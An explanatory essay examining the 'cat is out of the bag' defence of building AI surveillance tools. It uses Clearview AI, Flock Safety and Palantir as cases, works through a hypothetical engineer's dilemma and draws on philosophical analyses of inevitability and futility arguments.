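# The "cat is out of the bag" argument for building AI surveillance tools

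## What the argument says and who uses it

The "cat is out of the bag" argument (the out-of-the-bag argument, for short) is a defence of building dangerous technology. The reasoning is that the technology is already widespread, so abstaining (declining to build, sell or fund it) would make no difference. The conclusion is that building it is permissible, or at least that nobody can fairly blame the builder. People who build, fund or sell AI surveillance tools, which use machine learning to identify, track or profile people, often reason this way when critics challenge them.

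Someone can say the cat is out of the bag without concluding that people should keep building the technology. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI used the idiom word for word about PimEyes, a website that searches for faces, and added only that the cat would not go back in. Datanami's *Weighing the Impact of a Facial Recognition Ban* uses the genie and bottle version in an interview with Kjell Carlsson, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. Carlsson thought a ban on face recognition would backfire and wanted guidelines to separate ethical and legal uses from the rest.

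### Three statements

David Scalzo was an early investor in Clearview AI, whose software matches a photograph of a face against billions of pictures copied from the web. When the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill suggested to him that the product would end anonymity, he replied that because information constantly increases, "there's never going to be privacy." He added, "Laws have to determine what's legal, but you can't ban technology," and granted that this might lead to "a dystopian future or something". Hill published this defence of the company in January 2020, and *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible* (Read, 2020) quotes it in full.

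Taken strictly, that is a claim about the limits of law. Scalzo did not discuss what would happen if one investor declined to invest. Even if a ban failed to rid the world of face search, a few investors who declined might still slow a particular company down. To get the out-of-the-bag argument from his words, a listener has to assume that one person's abstaining is useless wherever a government's ban would fail. Read took the remark as part of a wider feeling that nothing can be done, as most people probably did. Scalzo's concession about dystopia also shows that he was not relying on the tool being harmless.

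The second statement comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services, police forces and immigration agencies. Over the weekend of 18 April 2026, the company posted 22 points on X, drawn from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. In one of them, quoted in DW's *Palantir* (2026), the company wrote that "the question is not whether AI weapons will be built" but "who will build them and for what purpose". Smith's *The philosopher king of Palantir* gives a fuller version, in which the company predicts that America's adversaries will proceed without stopping for "theatrical debates".

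Palantir was writing about weapons, so anyone who applies the sentence to plate readers or face search is making that extension themselves. The sentence does contain an inevitability claim, meaning a claim that a technology will be built and used whatever anyone decides. But it doesn't imply that abstaining has no effect. If it matters who builds the weapons, a firm that steps back changes the outcome, in Palantir's view for the worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful and middling’*, reads the point as an answer to employees who resist such work, and recalls that Palantir took on the Pentagon's Project Maven after Google, under staff pressure, declined to renew the contract in 2018. Davies (2026), in *Ramblings of a supervillain*, reports an objection from Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative site Bellingcat, that Palantir's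 revenue depends on the politics it advocates. Scalzo also had money at stake. Someone with a financial interest can still be right, but nobody should accept an inevitability claim on the word of a person who profits when others believe it.

Garrett Langley, chief executive of Flock Safety, made the third statement on 14 October 2026 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. Flock sells networked cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates. Langley said that if people want a society in which criminals are more likely to answer for their crimes, "we shouldn't pause progress". He compared surveillance technology with driverless cars, whose faults are a reason to improve them. He also complained that people judge technology against an ideal when they should compare it with the existing alternatives (Ramesh, 2026, *Flock CEO defends surveillance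 expansion as privacy concerns intensify*).

Langley's remarks don't imply that a pause would be futile. Telling people that they shouldn't stop something suggests that they could. TechRadar's *Flock CEO says ‘we shouldn’t pause progress’ of its ALPR cameras* includes the phrase "somewhat inevitable", but attributes it to TechCrunch's reporters, who were describing his position. Langley defended continuing because he thinks it is good. It is easy to confuse that with the claim that the technology is coming anyway, as the reporters evidently did, but a critic who disputes inevitability is answering a claim Langley is not on record as making.

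### What the tools do, and to whom

Face search identifies people from photographs. Datanami describes how the Indiana State Police found no match for a suspect's photograph among driving-licence and booking photographs, then identified him with Clearview in 20 minutes. Plate readers record where and when a car was seen. Flock has more than 100,000 cameras across the United States, according to Constantin (2026), *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*. Its search software also looks for people on foot from descriptions as vague as "woman with red handbag", according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. Other software joins previously separate databases. BBC Science Focus' *Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people* explains that Palantir's Gotham can link a person's arrest report, plate images, immigration status, finances and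 tattoos, depending on what the client may lawfully see.

Some of the harms that critics name have already happened. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that agencies have used Flock's national database to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement with deportations, and to try to track a Texas woman who had had an abortion. Constantin cites reporting that dozens of officers faced arrest, dismissal or forced resignation after abusing the database, many of them to stalk people. In *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*, a review of Hill's book on Clearview, Bailey (2024) notes that New Orleans police arrested an innocent Black man on a faulty match. He also describes an experiment by the Russian activist Anna Kuznetsova, who sent her own photographs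 to a black-market seller with access to Moscow's cameras. Two weeks later she received 35 pages listing some 300 sightings of her, along with correct guesses at where she lived and worked.

Defenders point to the crimes these tools help solve. Agencies used Clearview to identify people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Carlsson gave missing children as an example of a search few would want to stop. Langley pointed to hundreds of unfilled police posts in San Francisco, which technology might partly make up for. In August 2026, as dozens of cities were cancelling Flock contracts, several writers defended the company as vital, which Laperruque (2026) describes with some irritation in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*. Defenders can also claim that racial bias is less of a problem than it was. Datanami cited a US government study that found false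 matches up to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, but by 2024 Bailey judged that developers had mostly fixed this. Better accuracy would have spared the man in New Orleans, but it does not help Kuznetsova, because in her case the system worked.

### The engineer

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells evidence software to police departments. Her manager asks her to build a feature that links licence-plate records to face search. When an investigator opens a plate record, the software would search for the driver's face from the camera image and show a name beside the plate. She worries that officers will use it to follow people who have done nothing wrong. The manager replies that plate readers and face search are already everywhere, and that if she refuses, a colleague or a competitor will build it.

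A real company has advertised something very close to this. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) describes a May 2026 email in which a salesperson from VIDIZMO, a video-analysis firm, offered a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, one platform for searching Flock data and body-camera footage by face, vehicle or object. The department told Koebler that it never took a call with the company. Flock itself has promised not to add face recognition to its cameras. VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, thinks this is a mistake, because "all of these technologies are already implemented" and face recognition is "the way the world will have to be". His view is closer to the out-of-the-bag argument than any of the three statements above. But Khan also told Koebler that VIDIZMO had not yet built the tool that would bring Flock's data into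 its platform, so in late September 2026, at this vendor at least, engineers still had work to do before the product could exist.

Her manager's reply rests on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, if she had refused, a colleague might have finished the feature three months later. Her *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not, which here is three months of the feature's use. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. She is highly replaceable if ten colleagues could and would write the feature, and much less so if only she understands how the plate records are stored. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Finds a Way*, makes the same point about whole firms: "one company's red line is another company's business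 opportunity." He concludes that nobody should trust surveillance companies to regulate themselves, while her manager concludes that she may as well build the feature.

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. A consequentialist who is sure that a colleague would deliver the identical feature in the same week will see no difference between building and refusing for the people in the camera images. *Complicity* is moral involvement in a wrong that others carry out, through contributing to it or joining in it. If an officer uses the feature to stalk his former wife, the engineer who built it has helped to supply the means. One of the hardest questions in the dispute is whether she is any less complicit because another engineer would have built it.

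Whether she should have built the feature (*wrongness*) is a separate question from whether others can fairly hold her to account for building it (*blameworthiness*). If her manager had told her that only a missing-children unit would ever use it, and she had no reason to doubt him, she might have done something wrong without deserving blame. The out-of-the-bag argument therefore has a stronger conclusion, "there was nothing wrong with building it", and a weaker one, "you can't hold it against me". The stronger conclusion needs more support, and in conversation people under pressure move to the weaker one without saying so.

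### Three defences that come with it

Vendors seldom rely on inevitability alone. They also argue that the tool is legal, that it does more good than harm, or that the customer is responsible for how it is used. Unlike these defences, the out-of-the-bag argument depends on someone else being able to build the tool. If the engineer's company were the only one that could build the feature, her manager's reply would fail, but the other defences would be as good or bad as before.

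In a fact sheet included in a city council's meeting papers, Flock Safety makes the legal defence that courts have consistently found plate readers compatible with the Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional limit on searches. The company's model policy adds that the images come from public areas, where people have "no reasonable expectation of privacy". That position became harder to state without qualification in October 2026, when, Constantin reports, a US judge ruled that one police search of Flock's system was unconstitutional mass surveillance. The ruling concerned only that search, and plate readers remain in wide use. But even a perfect legal record wouldn't settle whether engineers should build these tools, since many lawful acts are wrong. Vendors sometimes acknowledge this. In a letter of March 2026, Palantir (2026) called its legal responsibilities "the floor" for its assessments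 of risk.

Langley's main defence was that Flock had improved millions of lives and that these benefits justified the mistakes made along the way. Scalzo used a version of this defence too, calling Clearview a valuable crime-solving tool in a passage of Hill's article that a reader copied into a comment of 20 January 2020 under Schneier (2020), *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*. Whether the benefits do outweigh the harms is a hard empirical question, but the defence is also in tension with the out-of-the-bag argument. If someone else would have built the same tool anyway, the builder deserves less credit for the solved crimes for the same reason that it deserves less blame for the stalking. A vendor can't consistently claim credit for the arrests and excuse the abuses as inevitable unless it holds that the replacement would have been worse, as Palantir does about weapons and Carlsson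 does about face recognition.

The customer defence is that customers, not vendors, control the tool. Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* says that local police or community groups decide who can use the system and how. Palantir described itself in 2020 as "a data processor, not a data controller". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* quotes this line and rejects it because Palantir's own human rights policy commits the company to more. Nicolas Prettejohn, Palantir's UK head of AI, told BBC Science Focus that the software is like Microsoft Excel: each client gets a separate copy, and Palantir has no control over the data inside. ACLU of San Diego's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argues that Flock may not unlock the door to people's location data, but it is responsible for "building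 the door and handing out the keys".

The vendors' own accounts of how they do business also count against the idea that responsibility passes entirely to the customer. Palantir wrote in its March letter that it regularly turns down work that does not fit its values. Langley told the San Francisco audience that Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law, but that it had not yet fired any. He also said that Flock offers recommendations and default settings but keeps mandatory rules to a minimum. A company that picks its customers, can drop them and chooses the defaults keeps some control over what they do. The engineer has a smaller share of that control and can decide, for instance, whether the feature prompts for a case number before it searches for a face.

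## Setting out the premises and the hidden steps

None of the people quoted so far set out the whole out-of-the-bag argument, and in conversation hardly anyone does. In full, it runs like this:

1. The technology is already widespread.
2. So the harm will come whether or not I build this tool.
3. An act that does not change the amount of harm is not wrong.
4. So building the tool is not wrong.
5. So I am not responsible for what people do with it.

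The engineer's manager stated premise 1, and he supported premise 2 by telling her that a colleague or a competitor would build the feature. He left her to fill in the rest. If 2 means that the same amount of harm will occur whether or not she builds it, then 4 follows from 2 and 3, and anyone who thinks she would do wrong by building it has to reject 2 or 3. The other steps follow less strictly.

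### From "widespread" to "whether or not I build"

How widespread these tools are is a factual question, and the answer varies by tool. But even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 follows only if somebody else steps in to do the same harm. Burglary is widespread too, but a burglar who stays at home still spares a house. The manager's version of the argument is better than the bare idiom because he named possible replacements.

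Even if someone else would build the feature, "the harm will come anyway" can mean two things. In ordinary speech, it means that some harm will occur even if the engineer refuses, because officers will still follow some innocent people. Premise 3 requires the much stronger claim that the harm would be just as great if she refused as if she built the feature. The manager would therefore have to show that the replacement would arrive just as soon, in the same departments, and be just as easy to abuse. If a rival's version asks for a case number before each search and hers does not, her refusal would probably reduce the harm, although some would still occur.

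The spread of the parts also doesn't show that anyone is about to combine them. VIDIZMO's unbuilt link to Flock's data is one example, and Clearview is an older one. After the New York Times revealed Clearview's existence, an article in the Australian magazine Inside Story pointed out that face search on this scale had long been technically possible, but that technology companies had not been keen to do it, or at least to be seen doing it. Anyone who had predicted in those years that a company would at once start selling police a face search of the open web would have been wrong, because several capable firms were choosing not to build it.

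The manager might weaken "will" to "very probably will", as he should. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes the same distinction about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across many kinds of task), separating people who think it is certain to transform society from people who think it is likely to. The distinction matters to a builder because if the chance that someone else would build the same feature is 90 per cent, her refusal has a one in ten chance of preventing it, and premise 3 no longer covers her case.

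### The moral premise

Premise 3 is the only moral premise, and people seldom state it. Without it, the manager has only predictions about other people's behavior, which don't settle what she is morally permitted to do.

The hidden premise sounds less like common sense once someone states it. Most people would think a pickpocket did wrong to take a wallet even if he was right that the next thief would have taken it. Anyone who agrees about the pickpocket but accepts the manager's reply has to explain how the two cases differ. The philosopher Jonathan Glover collected several excuses of this kind in the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about which of them work.

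Consequentialists come closest to holding premise 3, but they count every result of a choice, not only the harm. The manager's premise leaves out what else the engineer could have done with her time. Suppose she would otherwise have spent the same six weeks on software that blurs bystanders' faces in police footage. Then building the plate feature could be the worse choice, even if officers would stalk just as many people either way.

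### From "not wrong" to "not responsible"

Even if the manager has established that building the feature is not wrong, he can get from 4 to 5 only by assuming that people who act permissibly owe nothing for what follows. But someone who breaks a stranger's window to escape a blizzard does nothing wrong and still owes the owner for the glass. Similarly, if an officer uses the feature to stalk his former wife, the engineer may owe something even though she was entitled to build it. She might have to explain to investigators how the software logs searches, or close the gap that he used.

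The other conclusion can also be true on its own, as in the case of the missing-children unit. Her excuse there depends on what she knew, and it would be just as good if no competitor existed.

### Why a law is a different matter

Speakers often also conclude that laws and bans are useless. Scalzo's "you can't ban technology" is only that conclusion. It does not follow from anything in the list, and the best support for premise 2 counts against it. One engineer's refusal may achieve nothing because a colleague or competitor takes over the work, but a law can bind all of them. So someone who is convinced that refusing alone is pointless and would rather the feature did not exist has more reason to want a law.

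When Scalzo's remark appeared in January 2020, some governments had already restricted the tool he was talking about. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, reports that in mid-July 2019 Oakland, California, became the third US city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Those bans applied only to the cities' departments, so they are evidence that a government can stop one use in one place, but not that it can make the method disappear. Laws against burglary have never ended it either, and few people conclude that a country may as well repeal them. In the same month as Scalzo's remark, Schneier argued that a ban on face recognition alone might make little difference, since companies have other ways to identify people, such as the way they walk, and he therefore wanted wider regulation. If a narrow ban is too weak, that is a reason for a broader law, or at least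 not a reason for having none.

### How the wording works

Letting the cat out of the bag ordinarily means giving away a secret, and nobody can make people unlearn it. Much of what surveillance vendors sell, however, needs continuing work. Clearview's customers depend on a company that maintains a database of billions of photographs, and Flock's customers depend on cameras that someone has to install and keep running. If these companies shut down tomorrow, their customers' searches would stop, although engineers everywhere would still know how to match a face.

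The idiom also doesn't mention who let the cat out, whereas a sentence such as "the city council renewed the contract in March" names the decision-maker and leads readers to ask why it did so. The idiom describes a single event, too, but a network of 100,000 cameras results from many separate decisions, most of which somebody could have made differently.

"Is out" describes a finished event, but people also use it for things that are still going on. The European Conservative's *The Genie’s Out of the Bottle* is about British police and face recognition. It quotes Sarah Jones, the crime and policing minister, as promising that "we will expand its use", so the government was describing something it had yet to do. The article opposes the expansion and complains that officials treat it as a given, but its headline implies the same. Critics who use the idiom to express alarm can end up conceding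 the point they want to contest.

The phrase "the technology" causes a different problem, which media scholars call reification. Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, explains it as treating an abstraction as a single material thing, and cites Seymour Melman's remark that "there is no machine in general". In the engineer's case, "the technology" might be the mathematics of matching faces, which anyone can study. It might be the products on sale, such as Clearview's app. Or it might be the practice of putting a name to every driver in a plate database, which her company's customers cannot yet do with its software. The mathematics and the products are widespread, but the harm she worries about would come from the practice.

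Chandler concedes that reification is hard to avoid, since words like "society" involve it as well, so saying "the technology" is not in itself a mistake. We can test a claim that uses the phrase by putting the particular thing in its place and checking whether the sentence is still true. "Face search is already everywhere" may be true, but the manager needs the much bolder claim that software showing the driver's name beside each plate record is already everywhere.

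### The lazy argument

The *lazy argument* holds that effort is pointless when the outcome is already settled, and philosophers have debated it for more than two thousand years. The earliest surviving text to give it in full is Cicero's *On Fate*, and the Christian writer Origen told it as a story about illness. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to. If you are fated to recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to, a doctor makes no difference. So there is no point in calling one. Critics used the argument against people who believed in fate, such as the Stoics, because it seemed to commit them to an absurd conclusion.

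The Stoic Chrysippus replied that outcomes are not fated in isolation. If a coat is fated to survive, its owner is also fated to look after it, and if a patient is fated to recover, he may also be fated to call the doctor, so the outcome comes about through the effort. Leibniz gave much the same answer in his *Theodicy* of 1710, writing that an event "will happen because one does what leads thereto". He also complained that people used the supposed necessity of fate to excuse their vices, which is fairly close to the use discussed here.

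The Stoic reply is a good answer to sweeping claims of inevitability. If face search does reach every police department, it will be because engineers wrote it and councils paid for it. So even if it will happen, it doesn't follow that it would happen whatever all those people did.

Chrysippus's reply is much weaker against the manager, who doesn't have to believe in fate. He thinks that ten colleagues could write the feature, which may well be true. Chrysippus can insist that the feature will exist only if somebody writes it, but he can't show that it has to be this engineer. Origen's patient is different because nobody else can take his medicine for him. So the reply supports the idea that engineers and voters can change the outcome together, but leaves open whether one of them can do it alone.

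### Hirschman's futility thesis

The economist Albert Hirschman described a more recent related argument, the *futility thesis*, in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture drawn from the work that became his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He sorted the usual arguments against reform into types. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, and the jeopardy thesis holds that it will endanger something earlier reforms achieved. The futility thesis holds that the attempt at change is "abortive", because any change is superficial and leaves the deep structures of society as they were.

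Scalzo's remark about bans is a futility argument, while Carlsson's worry that a ban would backfire is closer to a perversity argument. Hirschman observed that it is hard to hold both at once, since a measure can't have no effect and also a harmful one, and that different critics therefore tend to make them. A vendor has this difficulty if they tell a city council that a ban would change nothing, and then that it would give the market to less scrupulous companies.

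The fit is imperfect, though, because Hirschman had in mind people who think that society never really moves, an idea he called a law of "no-motion", while people who make inevitability claims think that nobody can stop it moving. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, notes that the finished book also took on the favourite arguments of progressives, including a closer match, "the futility of seeking to impede the march of history". Hirschman had already conceded in a footnote to the lecture that reactionaries have no monopoly on arguments from futility.

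Dunn also identified a weakness in the futility thesis that applies to the engineer's case. Being told that an attractive action will have no important effect is a poor reason not to do it, and a worse one than being told that it will do damage. If her refusal would change nothing, then by the manager's own premise 3 refusing is not wrong either. The argument therefore favors neither building nor refusing, and the manager needs another reason for her to build, such as her salary or the crimes that the feature would help to solve.

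None of this refutes a futility claim, because Hirschman's labels only identify the type of argument, and sometimes attempts at change really are futile. Dunn thought that all three types could occasionally be urgent warnings. A writer in The New York Review of Books credits Hirschman with showing that such objections are "hyperbolic, and often wrong", and the word "often" seems accurate.

### Inevitability in the Senate and in Silicon Valley

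Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, traced the inevitability claim through six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Industry witnesses often raised three themes that senators also took up: that AI is inevitable, that it has tremendous potential benefits, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values.

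William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can send the software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, compared AI development to a gold rush and said of the pause some experts had called for, "I don't think it's going to happen". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never called AI inevitable, but Leach finds that assumption in the options Altman described. They were to give society time to adjust or to build a powerful system in secret and release it all at once, and they did not include not building it.

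These examples show that both senators and witnesses made the claim at the hearings, but not how common it was, because Leach gives no counts. Leach also thinks that the industry's way of talking shaped how senators saw their job. That may be so, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the genie metaphor from Dally. Blumenthal was predicting what people in a gold rush will do, which is different from thinking that no law could restrain them. The hearings also covered AI in general, with surveillance tools at most a small part of the subject.

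Leach's most useful observation for judging the out-of-the-bag argument is that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Dally, for example, explained that AI software is available to everyone, then urged the senators to preserve the US lead in the technology. The two remarks are compatible if the lead lies in something that can't be sent instantly, such as Nvidia's chips. But a government can control something like that, so AI would be only partly beyond control.

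Read, writing about Clearview in *New York* magazine, treats inevitability as one of Silicon Valley's founding principles. In his account, it has outlasted the optimism that used to go with it. Frightened critics and investors such as Scalzo now both believe that nobody can stop the spread of these tools, and the investors see this as a business opportunity. Read also reports that, after the original interview, Scalzo told Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, "It is inevitable this digital information will be out there." So Scalzo did eventually make an inevitability claim, but it was about data. Photographs can be all over the web without any company having indexed them by face.

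The sense of powerlessness that worried Read can also be self-fulfilling. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* argues that people who believe a trend is inescapable see no point in resisting it, and so nobody resists. Fisher and Severini find a related effect in the debate about artificial general intelligence, where the belief that it will transform society creates pressure to build it first. If all ten of the engineer's colleagues accept premise 2, each of them will be ready to take over from any of the others, and premise 2 will be true partly because they accepted it. That gives the ten of them a good reason to talk to each other, but it doesn't help the engineer much if she is the only one who has noticed.

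### Essential to customers, replaceable to critics

Vendors have to win over customers as well as answer critics. Bailey's review of Hill's book in Reason (2024) recounts an interview in which Scalzo told Hill that nobody could ban the technology and also that police love Clearview's app. Langley thinks that Flock has improved millions of lives. It is fair to ask whether a firm can consistently tell police departments that its product is essential while telling everyone else that its abstaining would change nothing.

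A vendor can say without contradiction that its surveillance product is essential and that "our abstaining changes nothing", if its rivals' products are nearly as good. The first claim compares having the product with having nothing, while the second compares it with having the nearest rival's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police department solves 100 more cases a year with one vendor's plate readers than it would with none, and would solve 97 more with a competitor's. The vendor's readers then add 100 cases by the first comparison and 3 by the second.

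To make this reply, the firm has to give up any claim to be special, which companies don't usually do with customers. Clearview would have had trouble making this reply in its early years. The Indiana State Police got a name from Clearview that they had not been able to get from their own photographs, and the alternatives they had tried were not nearly as good. According to *Inside Story*, technology companies had held back from building the same thing. If Clearview had held back too, something would probably have been different, at least for a while. Scalzo's position is easier to defend than the company's, because another investor might have put up the same money.

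A listener can therefore ask any vendor what its customers would lose by switching to the nearest rival. The answer is roughly what would change if the vendor didn't build its tool, and some of what it lists may be good. If the engineer's sales colleagues are promising police departments a link between license plates and faces that no competitor offers, her manager can still argue that a competitor will catch up, but not that one already offers the same feature.

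## Checking whether the technology is really out

The manager's first premise, that the technology is already widespread, can be true of one part of a surveillance system and false of another. Six questions help check it. Each needs an answer for a particular place and customer, and it also helps to ask who could reverse the situation and how long that would take.

1. The method. Do enough engineers know how to do this? Once researchers have published a method and shared code for it, it is out for good.
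2. A working product. Can a customer get something today that does the job? If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can withdraw it overnight. Software that customers have copied onto their own machines is much harder to withdraw.
3. The data. Does somebody already hold the records that the tool would search? Whoever holds them can delete them. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. But a holder can't delete copies that other people have made.
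4. The installed equipment. Are the cameras already on the poles? A crew can take them down in a few weeks, if somebody sends one.
5. The contracts. Who has agreed to pay for the tool, and until when? A city council can cancel a contract or let it expire, though a long term makes this slower and more expensive.
6. Legal permission. May this customer use the tool in this way, in this place? A legislature, a governor or a court can withdraw permission, sometimes within days, but only in its own territory. Often permission just means that nobody has made a rule yet.

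Data is the hardest of these to classify because it is easy to delete while only one company holds it but nearly impossible to recall once it has spread.

### Clearview before January 2020

Researchers had worked on face matching for decades before Clearview AI took it up. In a talk published by UVA Law, Kashmir Hill said the CIA secretly funded early attempts in the 1960s, which didn't work very well. Face matching started to work well only in this century, with faster computers, machine learning and a large supply of digital photographs. Clearview's main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. He acknowledged to Hill that he could build a face search engine because other people had already published the difficult parts.

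The method was out, but American police had no product like Clearview's. Their tools were mostly state-run and searched booking photographs and driving licences. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, told Hill that he had a stack of unsolved cases with pictures from cash machines and bank counters. Florida's system had found no matches for the pictures, but Clearview found one after another.

Larger companies could have sold such a tool years earlier. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said at a 2011 conference that face search was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then decided not to release. In 2018 Google's cloud business announced that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Facebook had also built a tool that could identify strangers, and according to Hill both companies judged such tools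 too dangerous to release. On a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, she called what Clearview did "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough".

These companies probably held back for legal reasons as well as ethical ones. Hill mentions that Facebook liked the idea of glasses that could tell wearers who they were looking at, but worried, with reason, that they might be illegal. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting face data, and Facebook eventually paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

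Both sides can use this history, because the big companies held back facial recognition for years but didn't stop others from releasing it. By 2016 a Russian app, FindFace, was identifying strangers from their profiles on the social network VKontakte, and by 2019 Clearview was selling to American police. After Hill exposed Clearview, Google demanded in a letter that it delete the photographs it had collected. As far as Hill knows, Clearview changed nothing and Google never sued.

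### Clearview's photographs

Clearview got some of its data from Venmo, a payment app. Venmo's home page used to display real transactions as they happened, with users' profile pictures and links to their profiles. Ton-That wrote a program that copied the page every few seconds, and he collected millions of faces this way. EFF had been pressing Venmo to stop making transactions public by default, and Venmo fixed the problem in 2021, after Clearview had already made its copies.

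Hill puts Clearview's database at 3 billion faces in the autumn of 2019. On the EFF podcast, she said it had reached 30 billion and Clearview claimed to add about 75 million images a day. By the time of her talk at UVA Law it was 40 billion, and by 2025 Clearview was advertising more than 60 billion. These are counts of images, so one person may be in the database hundreds of times.

Californians have a legal right to see what Clearview holds on them and have it deleted, but Hill found that fewer than a thousand of the state's nearly 40 million people had asked in two years. Such a right removes very little from a database of this size when each person has to discover and exercise it alone.

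Clearview restricts its search engine to the police, but other companies sell face search to anyone. PimEyes charges about $30 a month for 25 searches a day. It tells customers to search only for their own faces, but Hill found no technical measure to stop them from searching for others. She tried it on her colleagues, with their consent, and it identified one from a photograph of her in a Covid mask. PimEyes is hard to regulate because its headquarters are in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services are in the Caribbean, and its founder lives in Georgia (the country). There is a good case that face search products are already out.

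### Bans and fines on face search

Privacy regulators in Canada, Australia and several European countries investigated Clearview and found that it had broken their laws by collecting images of people's faces without consent. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has not deleted its database despite the fines. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not complied with the first decision. Clearview has no office in the European Union and has argued that the EU's privacy law doesn't apply to it.

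Regulators have more control over the customers than over the vendors. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police for using Clearview. A police force can't move to another jurisdiction, and the government controls its budget.

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the web or from security cameras. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule doesn't ban face matching itself, so a police force may still compare a suspect's picture with its own booking photographs, subject to other laws. It targets the building of face databases from scraped pictures, which Clearview did and Google didn't. A company with no European presence may ignore this rule too, but it will find it harder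 to sell openly in Europe.

As Hill told her audience, the answer to whether companies may do this in the United States has so far been "mostly yes". Illinois is the main exception. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under the state's law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country, and not to supply Illinois police for five years. The Department of Homeland Security has kept renewing its Clearview subscription. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to halt federal use of face recognition, but neither chamber has voted on it.

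Hill's best example of a reversal is the control of eavesdropping. In the 1960s Americans worried that wiretaps and tiny bugs would end private conversation. Congress and the states restricted eavesdropping, which is why most surveillance cameras in American cities still record no sound. Microphones are cheap and how to make them is widely known. The method, the products and much of the equipment have been available for decades, but the law has kept the practice rare. Those limits may be weakening. Flock now sells microphones that listen for gunshots, and Constantin reports that the company had to correct its chief executive's claim that they detect nothing else, since they also pick up fireworks and car crashes.

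### Flock's network in 2026

Clearview needs almost no equipment of its own because it searches pictures from other people's cameras, while Flock's business consists largely of equipment. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* that Garrett Langley and two former colleagues built the first prototype in three weeks at his kitchen table. Langley says the technology is "really simple": a car drives by, and the camera takes a picture and reads the plate. Building the network took nine years. It now covers more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, and the company's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026.

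The stored history makes Flock valuable to the police and also creates much of the danger. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, the police in Providence had only a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times, and got its plate number. They traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire within a week. A Florida officer, Christopher Goodson, used his department's access to Flock to watch for his estranged wife's car. He made more than 700 unauthorized searches between September 2024 and June 2026, according to Gioino, and was arrested in August.

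Counts of misuse vary by source. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many of them for tracking current or former partners. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists more than 150 cases, but that includes innocent drivers whom the police stopped because a camera misread a plate. The institute thinks its list is incomplete, since officers seldom have to give a specific reason for a search. Audits also suggest that some misuse goes uncounted, though they show why a raw count can mislead. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026) describes a review of 758 searches by the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia. The office flagged 85 for a closer look, and some turned out to belong to homicide and stolen-car investigations. At the University of Georgia, investigators found 85 unauthorized searches by one IT employee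 in the police department, some of them about a hit-and-run that involved his wife.

Flock responded to the criticism in August 2026 by recommending that customers delete records after seven days, down from its usual 30. A seven-day limit would have left the Providence police with a much shorter trail, although Flock reports that officers do over 90 per cent of searches made without a full plate number within a week. Customers don't have to follow the recommendation, and the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found in an audit that one of the city's agreements let Flock keep data for five years. Deleting a record also doesn't remove copies that departments in other states have already made.

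### Cancelled contracts

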